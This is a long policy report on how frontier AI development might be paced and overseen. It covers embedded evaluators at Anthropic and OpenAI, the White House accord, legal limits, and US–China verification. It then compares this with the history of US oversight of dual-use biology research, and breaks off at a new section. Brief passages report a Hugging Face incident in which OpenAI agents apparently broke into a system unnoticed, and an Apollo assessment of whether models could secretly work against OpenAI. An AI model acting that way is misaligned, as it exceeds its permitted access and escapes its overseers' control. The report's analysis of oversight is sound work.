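Embedded evaluators could check claims like these against a company's plans, logs and training jobs. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the office space, equipment and access Amodei promised, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it will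 generally try to share such details when they really matter. The team can't discuss its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

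Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the highest tier, and it can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms at length.

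| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Can't see customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
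| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI has opened source code, training data and monitoring systems to its evaluators as each assessment requires, but they have less access than employees have. thezvi notes that they can't read the company's Slack messages, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the team. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers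 whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise.

None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most important gap for pacing. If OpenAI agreed to a 90-day waiting period, none of these evaluators would be responsible for checking that it complied. METR's team at Anthropic is much closer to the kind of oversight a limit would require.

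Evaluators also need enough people and time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If inspectors have to catch about half of all breaches for a limit to hold, a team that size would struggle to do it.

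### Who should set the pace

Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision is based on the idea that a bank, like an AI company, knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Karpf thinks it fails at the most important point, since banks have supervisors only because the government requires them to.

Karpf expects companies to capture evaluators who have no government backing. He asks who will pay people with the same skills as Anthropic's staff, when the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators will depend on the industry if it pays them well, but will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth as much as the company staff at the next desk. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

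METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its evaluators may still want jobs at the companies they assess. METR's record so far doesn't suggest capture, since it has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning and said that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. The stronger part of Karpf's objection is about the company's power over the evaluator. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it, and it would be most tempted to do so when an evaluator's findings might stop a valuable training run.

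Karpf objects more broadly that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself, with rules that suit Anthropic. But Amodei wrote in his November essay, in a line thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If Congress passed the law that Amodei wants, a government agency rather than the companies would set the pace, and the evaluators would have the legal backing that Karpf says they lack.

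But Amodei's reply doesn't address who writes the law. Karpf warns against letting the industry shape its own regulation, and the draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October is a good example of the risk. Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the imminent harm exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. This power would be useless for pacing, because a regulator would have to wait until disaster was close. Companies have to explain what is technically possible, but legislators shouldn't rely on them to decide how strict the rules are.

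Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more with its existing powers. States can act too. California sued OpenAI in November, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such lawsuits add the penalty that voluntary promises lack, but they mostly punish companies for harm already done.

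### The White House Accord

The closest American AI companies have come to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

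Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
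3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose the ones that suit it.

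None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. The accord makes it harder for a signatory to refuse outside evaluators altogether, which is a useful step toward a limit. But it may also have made a weaker standard more acceptable. When OpenAI announced its four assessments, it linked them to the accord and, as thezvi points out, didn't mention Altman's stronger promise from 17 days before the signing.

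### What the law allows

Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing on a limit, but competition law is an obstacle. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

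The risk depends on what the companies agree to. Anthropic's six-week delay involved no agreement with anyone. A shared method for testing models is easier to defend than a shared cap on capability, because companies can still compete to build the best model that passes. If the government imposed the cap, companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

It isn't clear that the US government can impose a limit now. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to pace frontier development. A reader who replied to its proposals disagrees, because no existing federal statute explicitly covers training runs, the allocation of computing power or limits on capability. The government would have to rely on one of two broader laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president emergency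 economic powers, but the Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that these don't include peacetime tariffs, so judges may be reluctant to read a power over AI training into the act. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production, but Congress designed it to increase factory output, and using it to restrict data centres would be new.

This website comment isn't a legal opinion, but its argument is persuasive, and nobody in the exchange named a statute that clearly gives an agency the power to limit training. Other readers replied that the executive branch has pressured AI companies without a specific law. They are right about releases, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but that suspension relied on export controls, and training a model inside the United States isn't normally an export. In 2014 the government stopped some virus experiments by withholding grants,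 but it can't stop AI companies that way because they pay for their own research.

A new law would remove most of this doubt. Several proposals were circulating in June, when *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compared OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework with the bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act. The critical reader estimates that getting from a bill to an enforceable rule would take four to six years, because an agency would need money and staff, and then one to two years to write the rule. Another reader objects that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. They can both be right, since Congress can act quickly after a shock, but only if a workable bill already exists. Even then, an agency would need time to hire people who could judge a frontier model.

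### The United States and China

A federal law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If both countries are advancing equally fast and the United States halves its pace, a six-month lead would last one year and a 12-month lead would last two. The United States could therefore slow down alone for one to two years without falling behind, which is about as long as Amodei wants for alignment work. A longer or stricter limit would need China to join, and so would a short one if Chinese progress sped up.

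The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but they have not agreed on any limit to AI capability or training. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, an article for a group that supports the president, Salvador (2026) quotes Trump as saying in May that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", including on biological, nuclear and cyber risks. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote to his November essay.

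A hotline could stop a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain before Beijing treated it as an attack. But each government would have to report its own incidents, and it might not know about them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents had done until the victim announced it. A hotline also can't reveal that a country is secretly training a stronger model.

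How much one country would have to see to check another's compliance depends on the limit. Inspectors checking a cap on training compute would mainly have to find the chips and measure their use, as in the draft treaty. To check a capability threshold, they would have to test unreleased models, and to check a waiting period, they would have to see which model was doing which research inside a rival's leading companies. The limits that track the danger most closely are therefore the hardest for rivals to verify. Anthropic doesn't routinely show its model architecture even to METR, and it would be far more reluctant to show it to Chinese inspectors.

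Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals points out that the United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency only in 1988, after decades of negotiating with the Soviet Union over weapons whose effects everyone understood. AI inspectors would have less time and would be looking for something easier to hide than a missile.

China would need to detect violations sooner than the United States would, however. If China secretly broke a limit, it would first have to close its lag of 6 to 12 months, giving the United States time to notice and respond, whereas a violation by the United States would extend its existing lead. China therefore has more to fear from slow or weak inspection and little reason to accept a limit that only American evaluators can check.

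## How biology oversees dual-use research

The American government funds much of the research in biology and controls it mainly by attaching conditions to the money. Those conditions give researchers, universities and funding agencies several chances to stop a dangerous experiment, from the first draft of a grant proposal to publication. The American rules are the most developed of their kind, but the government has replaced most of them twice since 2024.

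### From accidents to misuse

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. They agreed to end a voluntary pause on most of this work, as long as laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned that principle into guidelines in 1976. University biosafety committees still apply them, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards.

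The scientists at Asilomar worried mostly about accidents. In 2004 a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed deliberate misuse in its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) explains that "dual use" had traditionally meant goods with both civilian and military uses. The Fink committee gave the phrase its present meaning in biology.

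The committee wanted experts to review seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out. These experiments would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it evade detection, or make a biological agent easier to use as a weapon. University biosafety committees would do the first review because they already existed, and journals would oversee publication themselves.

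The Fink committee also asked for a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its members are scientists and security experts. They can recommend that the government restrict an experiment or a paper, but they can't forbid either.

### Two papers on bird flu

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The virus didn't spread easily between people, but each team had produced a form that could spread through the air between mammals.

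No federal rule had required anyone to consider misuse before the work began. The government asked for the board's advice only when the papers were ready to print and nothing was left to control except the written details. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization later said at a workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Governance in Theory and Practice* (2018), that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, so if a problem first comes up there, oversight must already have failed.

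In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Health agencies and researchers with a good reason to see the details would get them separately. The journals were willing to wait but wanted the government to show that it could run such a system.

Ten days after the board's recommendation became public, the head of NIH and two senior colleagues defended the research in the Washington Post. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson complains that nobody had yet compared the risks with the benefits, and that the article discouraged other virologists from speaking up. He is a committed opponent of this research and his account is one-sided. But he identifies a real conflict of interest, because NIH was defending experiments it had paid for.

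The board met again in late March 2012 and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. Members now thought the papers would be less immediately useful to an attacker than they had feared. They had also heard new evidence, some of it confidential, that the findings could help health agencies recognise dangerous strains. And officials had found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them, partly because of export controls and freedom of information law.

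The legal obstacle to sharing the details selectively is a poor reason to think a paper is safe. The details are just as dangerous as before, and the only choice left is to publish or suppress them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had designed the meeting to produce the result they got. Both papers came out within three months.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments with more transmissible H5N1. It lasted a year. In January 2013 they lifted it only for countries whose governments had decided on conditions for the work, and asked scientists with US funding to keep waiting. The US health department published its conditions the next month.

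The moratorium did not settle whether to publish the papers, but it gave governments time to write rules before more experiments were done. It probably held because few laboratories did this research and they depended on a small number of funders. The scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided when the moratorium would end, which is a conflict of interest if it was meant to protect everyone else.

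The Netherlands applied the older meaning of "dual use", which refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. Its government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and made him apply for a licence before he sent the final version to an American journal. He got one in April 2012. Revill and colleagues note that governments now often use laws on civilian and military goods to oversee research, as the Dutch government did here. The licence requirement was legally binding, unlike the American board's advice, but it was still applied after the experiment.

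### Listed agents and listed effects

The first American policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) appeared on 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting. Research had to meet three tests to count as DURC:

1. It used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus or highly pathogenic bird flu.
2. It would have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat.
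3. Someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

The two lists make 105 combinations of agent and effect. A university can check a proposal against them quickly, and two universities should usually get the same answer. The third test needs judgement, but reviewers need it only for the few projects that meet the first two.

The weakness of this method is that it misses unlisted agents. None of the 15 listed agents was a coronavirus, so a project on SARS needed no DURC review, whatever it might produce. The bioethicist Alta Charo explained at the National Academies' workshop that the list was meant to pick out core concerns. A longer list would have caught more harmless work.

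The 2012 policy made federal agencies review the research they already funded. A second policy, issued in 2014 and in effect from 2015, gave universities the main responsibility. Researchers had to identify work that might fall under the policy, a university committee had to assess its risks and benefits, and the university and the funder had to agree on a plan to reduce the risks. A university that ignored these duties could lose its federal funding.

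### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

Accidents in 2014 were a stronger argument for control than any theory of misuse had been. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

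Whether the pause applied to a project depended on what officials expected the experiments to produce. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objects that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH held that this work fell outside the definition. A definition based on expected results invites such disputes, because the two sides can agree on what happened in the laboratory and still disagree about what anyone should have expected.

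Officials used the pause to commission a long study of risks and benefits. The advisory board used the study to write recommendations, and in 2016 it concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The pause lasted a little over three years, until the health department adopted a framework for that small part in December 2017.

The 2017 framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and seriously sicken or kill many of them. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more harmful. The framework had no list of agents, so a coronavirus could qualify. It exempted surveillance of natural viruses and vaccine development.

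NIH had to send any proposal that might create such a pathogen to a panel at the health department before funding it. Among other things, the panel asked whether the science was sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. It could recommend funding, funding with conditions, or refusal. But it saw only the proposals NIH sent, and critics such as Reason complain that NIH sent very few.

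### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

From 2017, American universities worked under two overlapping oversight systems, one for research on listed agents and another for research on pathogens that might cause pandemics. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined them into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern, with a much longer list of agents than before, and required review by the university and the funder. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and required approval from the funder's parent department as well.

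Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety staff viewed it and found that many of its requirements seemed unclear to the people who would have to apply them. Those staff never saw how it worked in practice, because on 5 May President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, instructing officials to replace the policy.

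The order also suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the University of Florida's *United States Government (USG) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, this included work in both of the 2024 policy's categories. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. Two days later, no other agency had issued guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities that had just written procedures for the 2024 policy therefore didn't know which parts still applied.

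The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, and they took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH paused projects that might fall under the order. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, says 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sort of sudden pandemic people had feared from H5N1.

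### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued the current policy on 20 July 2026. It replaces the 2024 policy, along with those of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven effects, and that could also result in "significant negative societal consequences". The list of effects is nearly word for word the same as in the 2012 policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson traces most of the effects further back, to the Fink report.

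The government now uses the list differently. In 2012 the seven effects triggered a review, and only when the research involved one of 15 agents. They now apply to research on any biological agent, including toxins, and can lead to a ban. The 2012 policy also made an exception for work that weakened a vaccine's protection if there was a clinical or agricultural reason. The 2026 policy has no such exception, though under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

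Research is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it probably won't have one of the effects but experts think there is more than a trivial chance that it will. The government can still fund it if an independent review body examines it first.

Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could accept a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified its risks. Now they mostly have to decide whether it crosses a line, which is hard to locate because "significant negative societal consequences" can include trade losses, a surge in hospital admissions or the release of hazardous information. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told the Chinese outlet that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict.

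Microbiologists have objected more strongly. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's official summary, says the policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. That is true, but it is less reassuring to scientists whose experiments are several years away from yielding such a product.

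Purely computational work is exempt from the policy unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new biological agent without breaking the ban, but the policy would apply to making that agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor advances that involve both biology and AI.

The policy is only partly in operation. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body. The deadline for their guidance is less clear because the policy gives 180 days in one section and 120 in another. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November, and says the university expects to have its own procedures in place by 17 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up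 to 16 November, still lists NIH's guidance as something to watch for. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist.

### One grant, step by step

Suppose a veterinary scientist at an American university applies for NIH funding to study how long a new vaccine for a livestock virus will keep working. Her experiments might produce a form of the virus that the vaccine doesn't stop. The virus doesn't infect people and is not among the 15 agents listed in the 2012 policy. Whether she needs a special review depends on the year she applies.

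| Rules | Does the study need a special review? |
|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | No, because the virus isn't on the list. |
| 2017 | No, because it couldn't cause a human pandemic. |
| 2024 | Only if the virus is on the longer list. |
| 2026 | Yes, if a vaccine-resistant form could do serious harm, for example to farming. |

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist is the first to classify her work. Everyone who applies for federal money for life-science research must state in writing whether the work meets either definition. She decides that hers is potential dangerous gain-of-function research. If she had decided it was the banned kind, she would have had to redesign the study or fund it without federal money.

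Her answer triggers a review by the university's committee, which needs at least five members with enough expertise to judge the work and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. A designated university official must then certify that the application is accurate, and the university can stop the project by refusing to submit the application.

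NIH checks every applicant's statement, including hers, and looks for risky projects whose applicants answered no. It can reject her proposal for ordinary scientific reasons, and must reject it if it finds that the work is banned or involves a country of concern. If NIH is still interested, it asks for a full risk–benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

The plan must change the experiments so that they can't become the banned kind, and add safeguards to ensure this. The researcher might drop the experiments most likely to produce a resistant virus, restrict access to the laboratory, tighten its cybersecurity and agree to tell a journal about the risks before she submits a paper. Under the earlier policies, a plan like this could make dangerous research acceptable. Now it must prevent dangerous research, so it may remove the part of the study that would have revealed the most about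 the vaccine.

The independent review body then receives the assessment and the plan. This single body serves the whole government and has members from fields such as microbiology, medicine, security and ethics. It should respond within 90 days, or 30 if a declared emergency or national security makes the project urgent. Its response is formally a recommendation, and NIH makes the funding decision. The policy doesn't settle whether an agency may fund a project the body has advised against.

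If NIH approves, the mitigation plan becomes a condition of the grant. The university committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan, and NIH must approve any changes. The review body publishes a yearly report on its recommendations.

Suppose that in the second year an experiment has an unexpected result, and the work may now meet the definition of banned research. The scientist must stop at once and tell NIH, the committee and the university's designated official within 24 hours. If the risk has risen but the work still seems to be permitted, she must also stop and notify them, and they decide whether to change the plan or ask for another review.

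Publication is the least controlled step. Journals may ask a researcher to describe her precautions and the committee's review, and the policy suggests but does not require that they examine papers on dual-use research more strictly than others. If the mitigation plan restricts what she may disclose, she must follow it as a condition of her grant, but the policy gives no official a general power to stop a journal from printing an unclassified paper.

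A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. This can happen even if a scientist fails to recognise that an unexpected result is dangerous. Anyone who gives a false certification may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

The penalties matter only if someone detects the violation. The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which applicants say that their work isn't risky. Even at that maximum rate, a laboratory that made four false statements would have about a one-in-three chance that none would be audited. The policy sets no minimum rate. Severe penalties with uncertain enforcement may also have the unintended effect of making cautious scientists avoid infectious disease research altogether,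 though the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to have that chilling effect.

### Control by licence

This oversight depends on federal money. A university that receives any must screen all its life-science research, including privately funded work, and report risky private projects to its main federal funder each year. But the ban itself covers only federal funding. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though ignoring them might count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract.

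Some American law applies regardless of who funds the research. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it can inspect those laboratories. It mainly controls who has the material and has much less to do with which experiments are worth the risk. Controls on synthetic DNA also focus on the material. By July 2027, researchers with federal funding will have to buy it from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

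Canada relies much more on statute. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in 2015, generally requires a licence to work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, whether the laboratory belongs to a university, a company or the government. An institution that wants to do research must explain how it will manage safety and security risks, including dual-use risks. Staff who handle the most sensitive agents need security clearance. Inspectors can enter a laboratory, the government can suspend the laboratory's licence, and serious violations are crimes.

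Canadian companies are subject to oversight even if they take no public money, whereas American companies can largely avoid it by not taking any. But a Canadian licence usually covers a laboratory and a range of activities, so the institution still decides much about whether and how a particular experiment should proceed. The American system gives risky proposals closer scrutiny, though only when the scientist applies for government funding.

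Countries can also rely on funders while keeping the rules simpler. According to the National Academies, the three largest funders of life-science research in Britain jointly require applicants to consider how someone could misuse their work. The World Health Organization's nonbinding 2022 guidance recommends a mixture of laws, funding conditions, training and checks by publishers, and lets each country choose what suits it.

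The American government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that funding conditions aren't enough, and that only a new statute could stop dangerous gain-of-function research by everyone in the country. Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and a Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber in September 2025. A board created by statute would be harder for the next president to abolish by executive order. But the bill covers only government-funded research, so the board would still have no authority over private laboratories.

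## What oversight in biology has achieved

Between December 2017 and July 2025, the American government's strictest review of pathogen research examined four projects. Researchers had to change three of them to make them acceptable for funding, and NIH didn't fund the fourth, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Defenders of the system can point out that no project got through unchanged, though critics can object that four is suspiciously few.

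### Four projects in seven years

NIH supports 200 to 300 projects a year that use agents on the 2012 list. Most of them don't make a pathogen more dangerous, so this figure doesn't show how many projects the review missed. Perhaps very few proposals met the definition. Scientists may also have dropped risky experiments before applying, in which case counting the reviewed projects understates the good the review did. Or NIH may have failed to refer projects it should have. GAO didn't check whether agencies followed their own procedures, so its audit doesn't show which of these happened.

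Funders may have failed to refer some research because the rule's wording was unclear. They had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that nobody had defined the phrase. One expert told the auditors that it could mean more likely than not or certain. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

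That institute had referred all three of the proposals reviewed by September 2022. Its own committee decided on referrals, so the institute was still choosing which of the projects it wanted to fund would go to the panel. The panel's advice wasn't binding, though NIH did add the panel's recommended conditions to the two enhanced-pathogen projects it funded.

The health department also kept the panel's membership secret. Officials said staff had received threats, which is a good reason to withhold names but not the kinds of expertise the panel had. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) proposes that the government publish each review in advance and that a senior official approve each experiment. The department did post short descriptions of the four projects online, but agencies don't publish their reports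 to the White House on how many dual-use projects they support and what safeguards those projects have.

GAO asked the department in 2023 to define "reasonably anticipated" and to explain how the panel worked. The department had done neither by December 2025. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reports that the department's inspector general had also told NIH to improve its oversight. The July 2026 policy addresses some of these complaints with an independent review body and a yearly report, but it has no track record yet.

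### What the rules missed

In April 2021 an American institution voluntarily told officials about planned research that could enhance the virus that causes Covid-19. Officials decided that hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus could cause another public health emergency, and in November they added these hybrids to a list of agents that laboratories must register before making or holding. The addition didn't cover a hybrid of two Covid strains that Boston University researchers described the next year. Critics are right that such a list is always likely to lag behind what scientists can make.

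Privately funded research is another gap in oversight. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had used private funding to build horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The American framework adopted that year covered only work that the health department might fund, and horsepox wasn't among the 15 agents on the dual-use list. A privately funded American laboratory could therefore have done the same work without review under either policy.

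Nobody knows how large this gap is. White House officials couldn't tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens is privately funded. In 2009, GAO recommended that a single body regularly assess the country's high-containment laboratories, and 16 years later the government still hadn't acted on the recommendation.

### What the rules cost

Many microbiologists have the opposite complaint, that the rules are vague and obstruct useful work. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall made this complaint about the funding pause within weeks of its start, in a comment on its "vagueness and costs" included in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). The vagueness is well documented, but harm to vaccine development and surveillance is harder to establish because both the pause and the 2017 framework exempted that work.

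The clearest example of the burden of oversight is officials' decision to leave the Covid virus off the list of agents that require registration. Listing it would have let them control risky experiments with the virus. But diagnostic laboratories would have had to report every time they found it in a patient's sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have done much of the work on treatments. The law let officials waive these duties for at most 60 days, and the pandemic lasted years. The rule was too burdensome to apply, so it gave no protection during the pandemic.

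No one has measured how many vaccines or treatments the rules delayed. The number depends on whether the restricted research helps to produce them. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, four said it had helped and four said it hadn't. One of the sceptics argued that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation discovered in a laboratory may never appear there. GAO chose some of the experts for their opposing views, so the even split doesn't show how opinion divides among scientists. Seven of the eight agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens.

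### If all research is dual-use

Sam Weiss Evans, a scholar of science policy, thinks better lists wouldn't fix the main problem. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Evans argues that all research is dual-use, so singling out a few dangerous projects and leaving the rest alone reflects a misunderstanding of how science works. Whether scientists think about misuse depends on how universities train them and what funders reward. Lists direct attention to hazards officials already know about, but new hazards are most likely to appear where nobody is looking.

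Evans gives the example of a drug company whose researchers had built software to predict whether molecules were toxic. They first considered how it could be misused when a security conference invited them to speak on the subject. They then used the software to generate 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours. No list of pathogens would have led anyone to review this work beforehand.

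Evans would keep the lists but rely on them much less. Starting in high school, students would learn to ask how their work could affect other people's security, as 6,000 a year already do in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Funders would add social scientists, security specialists and people from outside universities to the panels that judge grant applications. Agencies would treat new forms of oversight as experiments, record their assumptions, and publish what worked and what didn't. Evans would also reconsider a 1985 presidential directive that exempts unclassified basic research from security controls.

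These changes might well have helped the drug company, whose researchers said that the danger had never occurred to them. They would have made much less difference to the bird flu experiments, because Fouchier and Kawaoka were experts on the virus they were modifying. When scientists understand a risk and want to go ahead anyway, someone else needs the power to refuse. Evans explicitly isn't asking for more regulation, and the proposals give nobody that power. Reviewers would also have to choose which projects to examine closely, since they can't give every grant application the same attention. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026), by an international group of experts, relies more on refusal. The group wants funders and journals to act as gatekeepers, using a formal reporting standard for pathogen research.

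### Two estimates of the same risk

Under the 2017 framework, reviewers had to judge whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks. Two papers published six weeks apart show how much experts can disagree about the risks alone.

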